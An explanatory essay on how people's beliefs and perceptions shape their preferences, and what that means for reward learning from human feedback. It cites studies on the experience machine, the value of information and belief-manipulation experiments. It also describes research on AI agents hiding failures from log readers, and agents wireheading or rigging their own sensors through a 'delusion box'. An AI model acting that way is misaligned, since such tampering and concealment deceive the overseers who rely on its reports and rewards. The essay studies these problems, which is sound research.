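# How people's perception of the world enters their preferences, and what that means for preference models

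## How does a perceived world state enter a preference?

A preference is usually defined as a subjective comparative evaluation (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006), meaning that a person ranks one thing above another. Calling something "good" does not make that comparison. Economists, psychologists and philosophers build preference models, which are formal rules that link what a person wants to the choices she makes or the ratings she gives. They use these models to explain and predict behaviour, and sometimes to work out what would be good for the person. Over the past decade, AI developers have also used this kind of model to train systems on human judgements.

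A difficulty for all of this work is that people rank options as they understand them, and they may understand them badly. This matters more for some choices than for others. Choosing between two pieces of candy may require only a liking for one of them, but choosing a course of higher education depends on what a person believes it will lead to. According to the encyclopedia's entry, explaining that kind of choice requires the person's beliefs about how the world might be, their preferences over the possible outcomes, and a rule for combining the two.

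### From the world to a choice

The *world state*, written s, is how things actually are in the respects that matter to a choice. The person has no direct access to it. What she has is an *observation*, o: whatever she sees of the state or hears about it. From the observation she forms a *belief*, B(s|o), the probabilities she gives to the possible world states once the observation is in. Her *utility*, u(s), is a number for how good a state is by her own lights. Weighting each utility by the matching probability and adding up gives the *perceived value* of an option:

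perceived value = Σ B(s|o) × u(s), summed over the possible states s.

She then chooses, or at least tends to choose, the option with the highest perceived value. The *perceived state* is broader than the belief and covers her whole picture of the world when she judges, including how loud or large things seem to her and the concepts she uses to sort them.

A tenant wants a flat where she can sleep. She views flat A at midday, hears nothing, and believes with probability 0.8 that it is quiet at night. A quiet flat has a utility of 10 for her, and a noisy one has a utility of 2. Flat B has the same rent and rooms, but she knows from staying there that it has faint traffic noise, which gives it a known utility of 7. The perceived value of flat A is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so she takes it. Flat A turns out to be noisy, so she gets a utility of 2 instead of the 7 she would have had in flat B.

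Her tastes did not change between the viewing and the first bad night. Her perception affected her preference only through the weights 0.8 and 0.2, which were enough to determine it.

Utilities must represent the distances between outcomes as well as their order. Changing the tenant's utilities from 10, 7 and 2 to 10, 9 and 2 preserves the order but makes flat B the better choice. The standard way to fix the distances uses lotteries; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces it to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. For example, someone may prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Similarly, the tenant's utility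 of 7 for flat B means that she is indifferent between it and a flat with a 0.625 chance of being quiet, since 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 2 = 7. She therefore prefers flat B whenever she thinks the chance that flat A is quiet is below 0.625. If she had heard a bass line through the wall and lowered that probability to 0.6, she would have signed for flat B with the same utilities.

People do not always weigh outcomes this way. In the Allais paradox, many choose a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, then reverse their preference when a 66% chance of $2,400 is removed from both options. No assignment of utilities to the outcomes can reproduce both choices. The expected-value formula is a simplification, but it is useful here because it keeps belief and desire in separate terms, as Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty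 also does.

Now suppose an analyst knows how noisy both flats really are and which one the tenant took, but knows nothing about the viewing. If he treats her choice as a ranking of true states, he will conclude that she likes noise, because she picked the noisier of two otherwise identical flats.

*Taking Preferences Seriously*, Decancq's review of a 2012 book by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, quotes Hausman's example of the same mistake. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so his actual alternatives are death and eloping with her, and he chooses death. If choice defines preference, Romeo prefers dying to living with Juliet. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) discusses a similar case, in which Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi because he believes it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will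 probably mispredict what he eats next.

On the behaviourist reading of revealed preference theory, a preference in economics is a pattern in choices, so the tenant prefers the noisy flat by definition and there is no error to explain. But she will choose differently if she is told about the noise, and an analyst without a term for her belief cannot predict that change. Beck notes that models of consumer choice, where revealed preference theory began, usually leave beliefs out because they assume that everything the buyer believes about the options is correct. Decancq, himself an economist, is unsure how much this omission matters in daily practice, since most empirical work covers situations in which beliefs stay fixed. This is a fair point about prediction but a weaker defence of the analyst's conclusion about noise, because the tenant's belief could stay fixed and still be false.

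Hausman's own remedy is to separate two layers of preference. *Final* preferences rank the options themselves, such as flat A over flat B, while *distal* preferences rank their properties and consequences, such as quiet over noise. Beliefs about which option has which properties turn distal preferences into final ones. The tenant's distal preference for quiet was sound throughout, but her false beliefs about flat A turned it into a final preference for that flat.

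### Four gaps between the perceived and the true state

The tenant went wrong because a flat that is silent at midday may be either quiet or noisy at night. This is *missing information*, which means that the observation does not settle the state. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person judges an AI agent's work by reading a log. The agent has to install graphics drivers and then a package called CUDA, and it can run the second installation with error messages switched off. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the failure. The reader can only put a probability on each. Information can be missing even when everyone reasons well. If four in five flats that are silent at midday are also quiet at night, the tenant's 0.8 was exactly right and she was unlucky.

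A person can also see the whole current world state and still have *wrong beliefs about dynamics*, the rules by which actions change that state. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure quickly. A viewer compares two short clips. In clip A, the robot takes one step to the left. In clip B, it takes two steps and avoids the left edge. A viewer who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, prefers clip A, while one who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers clip B. Both viewers want the robot to reach the treasure, and both see the same squares. The tenant would be in this position if she had noticed the empty shop under flat A and wrongly assumed it would stay empty.

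*Distorted magnitudes* are differences between a thing's actual size and its perceived size. In the classic example, there are 1,000 cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each cup after it has one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a person who likes her coffee unsweetened is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. An analyst who records each indifference as equal utility must wrongly conclude that all the cups are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one solution, which is to add a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference. The person prefers X to Y only if u(X) − u(Y) is greater than δ, so small differences in utility can exist without showing up in her choices. A recording of last night's noise would have given the tenant the information she was missing, but it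 would not help her hear a difference in loudness that is too small for her to notice.

The last gap is *different concepts*. The tenant may sort flats into peaceful and not peaceful, where "peaceful" covers the courtyard, the neighbours and the feel of the stairwell as well as the noise. A data set with a decibel reading for every hour has no column for peacefulness. This gap can exist even if she knows every reading, because B(s|o) presupposes a list of states to which she assigns probabilities, and her list may differ from the one in the data. Lang and colleagues raise a related problem. They say that people in a complex environment do not form beliefs over the entire state, and that it may be better to model them as forming expectations about the features that matter to them. They add that if people could query an AI system about what happened, somebody would have to translate its description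 of the world into human concepts.

Several gaps can be open in one choice, and the choice alone will not show which.

### The choice rule of reward learning

Reward learning is the attempt to infer, from human choices, ratings or corrections, what an AI system should aim for. It is useful because a formula for a good poem or a kind tone is nearly impossible to write, but people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of outputs and ask which they prefer. They fit a reward model, a function that scores each output, so that preferred outputs tend to score higher. Then they train the AI system to produce outputs that score well.

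The questions come in many formats, from a thumbs up or down to an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert reports that in practice almost everyone reduces the comparisons to pairs of a chosen and a rejected output. He is sceptical of turning these pairs into a single score, because the theorem that justifies a utility function requires stable and consistent preferences, while human raters' preferences drift, depend on framing and are sometimes circular.

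The rule that connects scores to choices goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Let x and y be two courses of events, for instance two recordings of a robot at work or two sessions with a software assistant. The *return* G of each is its total reward, with later rewards possibly counting for less. The probability that a person chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = σ(β × (G(x) − G(y))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

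The function σ is the logistic curve, which equals one half when the returns are equal and approaches 1 as the return of x rises above the other option's. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is near zero, she chooses almost at random, and when it is high, she almost always picks the better one. With β at 1, she chooses x with a probability of about 0.80 if its return is 1.4 higher, and 0.993 if it is 5 higher. Since each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, developers can infer the differences from how often people choose each option. With enough comparisons, they can determine the whole return function up to an added constant.

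*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends the same form from comparisons to demonstrations and to a person stopping a robot midway. Stopping the robot counts as choosing the course of events in which it stays where it halted, and the probability of each choice grows exponentially with its reward.

The standard rule computes G from the sequence of states that actually occurred, and its formula includes no observations or beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy show how odd this can be even when nothing in the clips is hidden. If the robot receives a reward of −1 per step, clip A has a return of −1 and clip B a return of −2, so the rule favours clip A whatever the viewer believes about the edges of the grid. People do not seem to judge clips that way. Marklund and Van Roy cite 2017 experiments by Paul Christiano and colleagues in which reward functions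 fitted with this rule ended up including rewards that people were only anticipating.

Lang and colleagues keep the logistic curve but change its input to the returns the person expects given her beliefs. For each observed sequence, she averages G over the courses of events that she thinks might lie behind it. If she sees everything, this rule is the same as the original. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also puts beliefs into the Bradley–Terry rule, but it uses the estimates of the learning system, which cannot see the full state either, and does not model the human judge's beliefs.

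The two inputs lead to very different predictions for the tenant. Suppose each flat is a course of events whose return is its utility, β is 1, and many tenants with her tastes all view flat A at midday. They perceive flat A as worth 8.4 and flat B as worth 7, so about 80% of them take flat A. With the true values of 2 and 7, the standard rule predicts that fewer than 1% will. An analyst who fits the standard rule to their choices, and holds flat B at 7, can match the 80% only by raising the utility of a noisy flat. Flat A's utility has to be 1.4 higher than flat B's, so he assigns 8.4 to a flat that is worth 2 to each tenant.

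## Are preferences about the world or about a person's experience of it?

The tenant took flat A because she believed it was quiet, and she found out that it wasn't on the first bad night. Other false beliefs can last much longer. Suppose she also chose the flat because the landlord, who keeps a key, promised never to let himself in. He comes in most afternoons while she is at work and leaves no trace, and she lives there happily for ten years. On one view, she never got what she wanted, a flat that nobody else entered. On another, she got all of it, because all she can want is to experience her home as private. An analyst has to choose between these views before writing down her utility function, because the first makes utility depend on the world state s and the second makes it depend on her observations or beliefs.

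### The input and the object of an evaluation

The argument for the second view starts from the fact that nobody can compare two flats directly. The tenant compares her pictures of them, which she has put together from memories, photographs and what the agent told her, and even her idea of "the real flat" is part of a picture. Her preference may change if her picture of a flat changes and the flat doesn't, but it stays the same if only the flat changes. Supporters of this view conclude that she prefers a certain kind of picture, or the feeling it gives her. They often compare a person to a thermostat. We say that a thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees, but if we hold a candle to its sensor, the heating stays off while the room goes cold.

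The premises are true, and the formula for perceived value already contains them, since B(s|o) depends on the world only through the observation o. But they concern the *input* of an evaluation, which is the information a person bases it on. The conclusion concerns its *object*, which is what would have to be true for her to get what she wants. These can differ, as they do for beliefs. The tenant's belief that flat A is quiet is also in her head and also responds only to what she has seen and heard, but the traffic makes it false. If the argument worked for preferences, it would work for beliefs too, and people could have beliefs only about their own experience.

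The difference between the two kinds of object is easier to see in a choice about the future. Suppose a woman's brother is emigrating, and she must choose between two futures. In one he does well, but she never hears from him again. In the other he dies within a week, and a forger sends her cheerful letters every month. Either way she will forget that she chose. She could evaluate each option a by asking how the world would turn out:

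Σ B(s|a) × u(s), summed over the possible states s,

where B(s|a) is the probability she now gives to state s if she chooses a. Or she could ask what she would end up believing:

Σ P(B′|a) × v(B′), summed over the beliefs B′ she might later hold,

where v(B′) is a number for how good it is to hold that belief. The first calculation favours the living brother and the second favours the letters. She carries out both entirely in her head, using only what she believes now, so the fact that evaluation happens in the head cannot tell us which one she uses.

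Someone who thinks that all preferences are about experience can reply that she rejects the letters because the thought of them hurts now. That may be true, but the thought hurts because she is picturing her brother dead. She can also picture her own later state of mind, which would be cheerful. Even if she evaluates the options by how the thought of each one feels, those feelings still respond to what happens to him. A thermostat, by contrast, has no model in which the room and the sensor reading are separate things, so it could not prefer a warm room to a warm sensor.

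In a more technical version of the argument, the options a person ranks are her own thoughts, and because thoughts are private, no two agents can rank the same options. This gives an analyst good reason not to assume that her word "peaceful" and a column in his data refer to the same thing, which is part of what AI researchers call the pointers problem. But it doesn't settle what preferences are about, since two flatmates can picture the front door quite differently and both want it locked.

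So far this only shows that preferences *can* be about the world, and some clearly aren't. A person who likes unsweetened coffee probably wants a certain taste, so a perfect imitation would satisfy them. To find out which kind a given preference is, we need cases where the person's experience doesn't match the world.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described the best-known case in 1974 and revised it in 1989. A machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once connected, you will not remember choosing it, and everything will feel real. Other people can have machines too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asked whether you would connect for the rest of your life. He expected most people to refuse, and he took the refusal to show that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from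 the inside.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the thesis that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person who lives it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains the usual argument, which is that most people choose reality, and the best explanation is that reality is valuable in itself. Nozick was right that most people choose reality. When Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, 66 chose reality.

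Another possible explanation is *status quo bias*, an inappropriate preference for leaving things unchanged. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the question, as Adam Kolber had suggested in 1994. He told students to imagine that their lives so far had taken place in a machine, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. Their answers depended heavily on what life outside was like. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that 87% preferred to stay connected when their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50% when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco. According to Weijers, 59% stayed in a version that said only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew.

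The most often repeated figure is the 13% who chose reality over the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it without mentioning the prison, which makes the reversal look much more dramatic than it was. Each condition also had only 24 students, so 13% is three people.

Even so, the results weaken Nozick's inference. If many people would stay in whichever life they already had, their refusal to plug in is poor evidence that they value reality. De Brigard still holds this position in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he attributes the refusal to psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion. He also points to virtual worlds like Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

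But the reversed scenario has the same defect, except that it now favors the machine, because the machine is the status quo. People would also have to give up everyone they know to leave it. Half of the students in the Monaco condition were willing to do that, though they may have wanted the money and pleasure more than the reality.

Weijers tried to write a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and must now settle in one of them. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. About 55% of the students said that the machine would be best for him, compared with 16% who, in Nozick's version, would plug in themselves. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers split this difference of about 40 percentage points into steps.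 Removing irrelevant details from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and neutralising the status quo for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken people's attachment to their present lives, so status quo bias could account for as much as 24 points, which would still leave 16 to the wording.

Rowland noticed that Boris's two lives also differed in pleasure. A person may care about reality and still think that a great deal of pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story to make both lives equally long and happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 (90%) chose reality for Boris. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

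The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this study because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. I don't think this objection succeeds, for reasons given in a footnote to the study. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two boxes. Participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

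The two studies are consistent with each other. When nothing else is at stake, nearly everyone gives some weight to contact with reality, but about half choose the machine when it offers far more pleasure. A 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven also suggests that people value contact with reality. In it, 29% accepted an experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that would provide the pleasure and leave their perception of the world intact. A pill is also more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may explain part of the gap.

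All of these experimenters were interested in well-being, so they treated as mistakes some answers that are useful evidence here. Participants who refused the machine wrote things like "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". That answer breaks the rules of the thought experiment, in which people are supposed to set other people's needs aside, but wanting one's children to have a parent is clearly a preference about the world. Other refusals reveal little about what participants value, because their perceived state differed from the one in the questionnaire. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's test of Nozick's scenario rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down.

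The 2018 experiments by Weijers are harder to interpret. Of 140 Americans, 42% said they should accept a place in a machine. Among another 101, who were told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68% said so. People may have wanted real contact with their families and found reality much less appealing without it. But people who cared only about experience would also have become more willing to enter, because only the machine now offered them the experience of a family.

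People's answers to hypothetical questions about tanks and strangers make it hard to argue that *all* preferences are about experience. Status quo bias would then have to explain every refusal, including those in Rowland's version, where Boris had no single status quo and no pleasure to gain. But these answers can't establish how much weight people give to reality in their own lives.

### A test with free information

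A second way to separate the two kinds of preference is to offer someone free information before she makes a choice. If her utility depends only on world states, accepting the information never lowers her expected utility. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967.

Let u(a, s) be the utility of taking option a when the state is s, and let P(s) be her probability for s before she looks. Without the information, she picks the option a* with the highest expected utility:

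V₀ = Σ P(s) × u(a*, s).

If she looks first, she sees some observation o, updates her belief to B(s|o), and picks the best option given that belief. Before looking, she expects

V₁ = Σ P(o) × [the highest value, over all options a, of Σ B(s|o) × u(a, s)].

After any observation she could still take a*, so the highest value is at least as great as the value of a*. Therefore

V₁ ≥ Σ P(o) × Σ B(s|o) × u(a*, s) = Σ P(s) × u(a*, s) = V₀.

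The middle step holds because her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she is to reach them, average to her present belief. The gain is strictly positive if some possible observation would make another option better than a*.

If the tenant could have visited flat A at midnight for free, she would have learned whether it was quiet. She would have had a 0.8 probability of finding it quiet and taking it, for a utility of 10, and a 0.2 probability of finding it noisy and taking flat B, for a utility of 7. Her expected utility would have been 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, compared with 8.4 without the visit.

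The proof fails if a person's utility depends on her own beliefs. Consider a woman with an even chance of carrying the gene for an incurable disease. Suppose her peace of mind is worth 10 if she is certain she is healthy, 0 if she is certain she will fall ill, and 8 while she doesn't know. A free and perfect test gives her 10 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 5, less than the 8 she has without it, so she refuses. The test might also help her plan her life. If better plans are worth 2 to her on average, she still refuses, since 7 is less than 8, but if they are worth 4, she takes the test.

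The shape of v matters here. If not knowing were worth exactly 5 to her, the test would leave her expected peace of mind unchanged, and if it were worth 3, she would want the test even with no plans to make. Accepting information is therefore weak evidence that someone cares about the world, because she may just hate uncertainty. Refusing it is stronger evidence that she cares about her experience, as long as getting the information has no other drawbacks. A tenant might skip the midnight visit because it would annoy the landlord, and a patient might avoid a test because an insurer could ask for the result.

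An analyst could count the woman's peace of mind as part of the world, so that her utility is still over world states. But the test would then change the state as well as reveal it, and the proof assumes that the test only reveals it. Either way, her own beliefs are among the things she cares about.

In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy extended expected utility theory to include feelings people have before they learn the outcome, such as anxiety and hope. In their model, these feelings can make a person's choices inconsistent over time. She may prefer one plan while she dreads the outcome and another once the dread has passed.

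Decisions by people at risk of Huntington's disease provide real-world evidence. The disease is fatal, each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a genetic test predicts it almost perfectly. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and E. Ray Dorsey reported in 2013 that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms, even though it costs little. Those who had not been tested were optimistic about their health and made decisions about things like retirement as if they did not have the disease. People who knew they had it decided quite differently.

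That last comparison matters most for the free-information test. It suggests that knowing their result would have changed what many untested people did, so someone who cared only about outcomes should have wanted to know. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey propose that people hold on to hopeful beliefs because they are pleasant to live with, and accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange. This goes further than the example of the woman above, who knew that her chances were even.

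### The delusion box

We have to infer whether a person's preference is about the world or about their experience of it, but the designer of an artificial agent decides this, sometimes without noticing. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what happens when an idealised agent can tamper with its own inputs. A *delusion box* sits between the agent and its environment and applies a function d to each observation before the agent receives it. At first d changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action.

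They consider four agents, each maximising something different. A reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward signal, which arrives as part of its observations. It can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to such a box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. With an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds, which an agent that explores its surroundings can easily reach.

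The second agent's designer defined its goal in terms of observations, so the agent feeds itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. The third agent tries to predict its next input, so it makes the box produce something predictable. Only the fourth, which seeks knowledge, avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments more than as strict proofs.

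People would be like the first three agents if all their preferences were about experience. Everitt and Hutter (2016) write in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter Nozick's experience machine, but an agent with utility over states of the environment would not. The name *wireheading* comes from experiments that began in 1954, in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. Hibbard (2015) recounts in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that rats in later experiments chose the lever over food to the point of starvation.

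An agent can't compute its utility from the true state of the world, to which it has no direct access. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing it in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from the history h of its actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the states in that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z|h) × u(h, z), summed over the histories z that the modelled world may have gone through.

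This has the same form as perceived value, with the model's probabilities replacing B(s|o). Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. He bases that judgement on his observations, but it is about the dogs.

One of his examples shows why such an agent leaves its sensors alone. A switch that the agent can observe keeps its position for four time steps and then takes a random one. The agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the switch's next position. If it watches the switch, it can be certain on three steps out of four and must guess on the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. An agent with utility over states therefore does worse by tampering, because it loses useful information. For this to work,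 the history h has to include the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent would have no record of its tampering and would believe the faked observations.

Hibbard acknowledges the proposal's limits. He gives two worked examples but no general proof. If the environment is fully predictable, an agent that has learned it perfectly has no further use for observations, so the argument no longer gives it a reason to keep its sensors accurate. The agent's model can also be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. His preference, like the tenant's, is about the world, but that doesn't prevent him from having false beliefs about it.

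It is also difficult to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as those of a particular person and their health, to match to structures in the model it learns, but the descriptions may match nothing. Everitt and Hutter add that if the agent uses a neural network, the designers may not understand its internal representation well enough to say which states are good.

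Everitt and Hutter propose that the agent should learn the utility function instead, treating rewards as evidence about it. But the agent can fake this evidence, and they show that without a further restriction it behaves just like an agent that maximises reward. Their restriction allows only actions after which the rewards the agent expects to see match those that its beliefs about the utility function would imply. Suppose a chess program could rig its sensor to report a win every time. It would then expect to see a win with near certainty, but its beliefs about which positions are winning would give a much lower probability, so the restriction rules this out. The designer no longer has to specify the utility function, but must still give the agent initial probabilities over possible utility functions, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do that reliably.

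## Do choices change when only the perception of the world changes?

According to the formula for perceived value, a change in belief alone can reverse a preference, as it would have for the tenant. But people may not follow the formula. For example, someone comparing two clips of a robot might choose the one they like the look of, without considering what would happen next.

An experimenter who wants to test this has to change what people believe without changing what they want. A sentence or a short video is often enough to change a belief. Keeping wants fixed is harder because nobody can observe them directly. Experimenters usually give everyone the same goal, randomly assign who receives which information, and assume that the information doesn't change how much anyone cares about the goal.

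### Planning a route past the holes

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, used this method with 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University. The participants helped an elf called Elfie plan routes to a cookie across a 6-by-12 grid of tiles with 12 to 25 holes. The researchers worked out the best routes using a reward of −1 for each step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for falling into a hole.

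Elfie's best route depends on whether the ground is slippery. If it is stable, she never slips and can safely take a short route along the edge of a hole. If it is slippery, each tile next to a hole gives her a one-in-three chance of sliding in. That is an expected loss of about 33 points per tile, so a detour of several steps is well worth taking.

In the first of the experiment's two stages, everyone learned the goal and saw pictures of both grassy and icy ground, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to play on one or the other. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes and on a route away from them. They also drew their own routes. These ratings and routes recorded what each person believed and did before the manipulation.

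At the start of the second stage, half the participants read a message saying that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, and the other half read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone again rated the risk of slipping, then gave feedback in three games of five rounds each. In the comparison game, they chose between two routes. In the correction game, they dragged points on a route the program had drawn. In the intervention game, they could place up to five obstacles, each of which made Elfie stop and replan from that point.

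Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. If they had watched her slip, or walk safely along an edge, they would have learned about the ground from that, and their beliefs would have shifted away from what they were told in the message.

For each game, the researchers measured how far a participant's routes were from the best routes for slippery ground and from those for stable ground. They combined the two distances into one score, which is higher for more cautious routes.

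A difference in scores between the two groups would show that the message mattered, but not why. A participant might read that the ground is slippery, not believe it, and still choose long routes because she guesses that the experimenters want her to. Shaheen and colleagues therefore used *mediation analysis*, which divides the effect of the message into a part that runs through a measured belief and a remainder. They first estimated a, the effect of the message on the rated risk of slipping, and then b, the difference in feedback that went with a one-unit difference in rated risk among people who had read the same message. The product a × b is the effect that runs through belief, and c′ is the remainder.

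The table compares people who read that the ground was stable with people who read that it was slippery. The units are standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| a: message on rated risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| b: rated risk on feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| a × b: effect through belief | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| c′: remaining effect | −0.48 | −0.66 |

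The last two rows add up to the whole effect of the message, which was about one standard deviation on both grass and ice. Rated risk accounts for roughly 55% of that effect on grass and a third on ice, though the difference between the two effects through rated risk could easily be chance. Those two effects average −0.46, with an interval from −0.65 to −0.28.

Shaheen and colleagues fitted one model to all three games, so they report effect sizes for grass and ice but not separately for comparisons, corrections and interventions. They tested whether the type of feedback changed b or c′ and found no significant difference (all p ≥ 0.12). They conclude that developers can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. That seems right as a warning, but with only about a hundred people on each kind of ground, the test doesn't establish that the effects are the same for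 all three types of feedback.

The messages were randomly assigned, so the estimated effect of the message on feedback is reliable. The division of that effect into two parts is less reliable because the ratings were not randomised. A nervous person may rate every edge as dangerous and also prefer long routes on any ground, which would produce a positive b even if belief had no effect. Adjusting for the ratings and routes from the first stage reduces this problem but may not remove it. The division could also understate the effect of belief, because a single question with five possible answers is a crude measure of what someone believes about the ground, and some of the remaining effect may run through belief as well.

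People's wants may also have changed. The researchers were careful to describe the ground without recommending a route, but one message opened with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", and a reader might have responded to the second by caring more about keeping Elfie out of the holes. Another possibility, which Shaheen and colleagues raise but did not test, is that planning may feel harder on dangerous ground. They also note that their messages were far more drastic than most real misunderstandings.

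Watching Elfie walk may not correct a person's false belief about the ground. Someone who wrongly thinks that the edges are slippery can keep steering Elfie away from them and so never see that they are safe.

### A good driver and a bad driver

The participants in that experiment held beliefs about the ground, but people who judge a machine's behaviour may also hold beliefs about whether the machine can repeat what it has just done. Suppose one clip shows a car driving straight to its destination along the edge of a cliff, and another shows it taking a longer road inland. The car drives well in both. A viewer will prefer the quick route if she trusts the car, but the inland road if she expects it to swerve next time, even though the clips and her concern for speed and safety are the same in either case.

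Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, put this kind of belief into the logistic choice rule. The standard rule compares the returns of the two clips. Another existing rule compares how good the actions in each clip were, assuming that the machine behaves optimally afterwards. Their version replaces the optimal machine with the one that the viewer imagines:

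P(x over y) = σ(β × (A_b(x) − A_b(y))).

A_b(x) is the total *advantage* of the actions in clip x, possibly with less weight on later actions. An action's advantage is the value of performing it and then letting the imagined machine carry on, minus the value of letting the imagined machine act from the start.

Suppose a machine can make a safe move worth 0 or a risky move that will either win 1 or lose 1. A viewer who thinks it will win nine times out of ten values the risky move at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A viewer who thinks it will win four times out of ten values it at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Both moves start from the same position, so the subtracted term is the same for both and cancels out. With β at 1, the first viewer prefers the risky move with probability 0.69 and the second with probability 0.45, even though they assign the same utilities to winning and losing.

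To test whether real preferences depend on such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. The control group saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. One clip in each pair showed faster driving that could end badly if the car carried it out imperfectly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

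The researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, then had the language model GPT-4 rate how safe the written answers made the car sound. The ratings were lower after the crash video, so the video seems to have changed what people thought of this car.

Preferences changed too. People who had seen the bad driver favoured cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The difference had a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues call a small effect. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the bad driver gives the more cautious answers about two times in three, leaving ties aside.

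However, neither the group that saw the crash video (p = 0.229) nor the group that saw the good one (p = 0.847) differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore shows that the two videos led to different preferences, but not which video changed the preferences people would have had anyway.

The result also depends on a lot of filtering. Only 146 of the 259 participants passed the attention checks, which required them to strongly prefer good driving over a crash and over running a red light, and to say they were extremely confident. The researchers then randomly removed eight more to leave 46 in each group. They kept only the answers that the remaining participants gave with extremely high confidence, and averaged each person's answers into one number.

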